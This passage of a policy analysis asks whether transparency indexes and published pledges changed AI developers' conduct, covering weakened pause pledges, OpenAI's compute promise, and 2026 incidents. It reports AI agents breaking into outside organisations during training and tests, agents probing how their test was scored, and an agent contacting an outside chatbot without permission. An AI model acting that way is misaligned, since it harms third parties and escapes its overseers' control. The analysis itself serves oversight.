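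The audited companies' improvement is better evidence of changed practice than a rise in disclosure, because outsiders tested the products themselves. The results also suggest that the improvement wasn't just general progress in the industry, which Amazon and Kairos should have shared. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for those two companies, which may have been improving from an even worse start. The audited companies could also have focused on a test they had already seen. The audit had given them a specific fault to fix, as the public report did for low-scoring hospitals in Wisconsin.

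Interviews provide some further support. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Kogen (2022) of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which covered 26 companies. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from groups including 11 companies and 14 civil society organisations. She concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and was useful to campaigners. But people inside a company, like the aid officials interviewed about their own index, may not know which pressure was decisive.

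### Weaker pledges to pause

As developers published longer safety frameworks, several weakened the most demanding promise in them: to stop if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for this and called it a "moving goalpost". Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

Anthropic's case is the clearest. Under its original scaling policy, published in 2023, it would pause if its models approached a set level of danger before it had the matching safeguards. Under version 3.0, which replaced that policy in February 2026, it would pause for lack of safeguards only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), as did Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*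 (2026).

That extra condition could make the pledge irrelevant in a close race. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was only slightly behind on another. Unless Anthropic measures its lead in some other way, it would not have been obliged to pause then, however dangerous its model was.

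Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some force, because one company's pause does little about the danger from another company's model. It is weaker when the danger comes from the careful company's own model, which would do no harm if the company stopped. And if every developer waits for a comfortable lead before pausing, no company in a close race will pause.

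Developers have offered a collective promise instead. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

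Being scored on the AI Safety Index does not seem to have deterred Anthropic from weakening its published pledge. The company had the highest overall grade in the winter 2025 edition, a C+, and weakened the pledge about two months later. In the next edition it again ranked first with a C+, so the change had little apparent effect on its grade.

Competition is the most likely cause, since Anthropic gives it as the reason and other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI had already said in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The legal risk of keeping Anthropic's old pledge was probably small. California's law had made frameworks enforceable only weeks before Anthropic's revision, but Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with it.

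Because Anthropic had published its original pledge, the reviewers could compare the two versions and urge Anthropic to reverse the change. If the pledge had been an internal rule, Anthropic could have dropped it without anyone outside knowing. But version 3.0 also committed Anthropic to publishing new documents, including regular risk reports, so an index that only counted publications could have raised Anthropic's score for a revision that weakened its main promise.

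### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Promises about resources are harder to follow than promises in a framework. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years.

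In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

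The pledge's wording would have made it hard to enforce even if OpenAI had published its accounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023 and was using 4,000 units a year by 2026. If the pledge meant 20% of the original amount, spread evenly over four years, the team would get 50 units a year. If it meant 20% of whatever OpenAI was using, the team would get 800 units in 2026, 16 times as much. The smaller figure fits the original wording better, but readers who remembered only "20% for safety" would expect the larger one.

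Publishing the pledge may have helped OpenAI recruit researchers, and it gave journalists something definite to check, but it didn't guarantee the promised resources. One possible explanation, which Leike's account supports, is that the company's products competed for the same chips. Another is conflict among OpenAI's leaders, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. No transparency index had scored OpenAI when it made the promise, so the case provides no evidence about whether a ranking would have helped.

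The 2025 edition of Stanford's transparency index has an indicator for whether a company discloses how it divides computing power among the teams that build and release its model. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek earned that point. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points on computing power, so an outsider still couldn't check a pledge by either company to devote computing power to safety research. Even an answer that met the indicator might not be enough, because the company would have to list safety research separately and report it every year.

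### What followed the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand what had happened at OpenAI and prevent it from happening again. The order of events helps show what publication could have caused.

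| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests dating back to April |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned training run |
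| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts the training run it had held back |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |

Outsiders confirmed much more about OpenAI's incident than about Anthropic's. The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it. METR then examined OpenAI's records and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying more to understand how their test was scored than to steal the answers.

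Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the company's account, including its statement that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Readers can reasonably believe such admissions but have less reason to assume the list is complete.

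The detailed reports of 26 August can't have caused OpenAI's training pause, because the company had announced the pause eight days earlier. The incident itself is a better explanation. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could attack another company without its knowledge, and it would have had reason to stop and investigate even if nobody else had found out. But by then the attack was public and politicians were asking questions, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused for as long if the attack had stayed private.

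Two days after the reports came out, OpenAI ended a precautionary pause and started its largest training run. The company may have finished its new controls and its investigation at about the same time. It may also have found it easier to resume after explaining itself publicly, since a report can relieve pressure on a company as well as create it.

Hugging Face's disclosure probably had more influence than OpenAI's own report. It came four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, and it may have prompted or sped up the search. It also left OpenAI with little choice about going public. If Hugging Face, the victim, had stayed silent, OpenAI could have met any duty to report the incident to California without telling the public, because the state keeps such reports confidential.

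One company's bad publicity may also have affected another. Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The OpenAI case could have led Anthropic to check its records and discover a danger, or it could have made Anthropic more willing to disclose incidents it already knew about. In the second case, publicity would have changed only what Anthropic told others.

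When Anthropic learned of the incidents also affects how to interpret the measures it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If it had known about the incidents since April and tightened its training only after disclosing them, publication would look like an important cause. If it discovered them in July, the discovery would be enough to explain the response.

New incidents and test results also explain OpenAI's later decisions better than any published report does. On 20 September one of its agents contacted an outside chatbot without permission during training. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.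 OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. It released GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn.

Publication probably contributed more to outside scrutiny than to OpenAI's decision to pause training. The promises of embedded evaluators came in September, after two months of public argument about the incidents, and California sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI could still have paused its training if the incidents had stayed private, but politicians, customers and rival companies would have had much less reason to demand outside scrutiny.

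The pauses also show that a published pledge can be a poor guide to what a company will do. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their promises to pause, yet both stopped some training that summer. They were responding to harm their systems had already done to other organisations, although the original pledges were meant to make them stop before such harm occurred.
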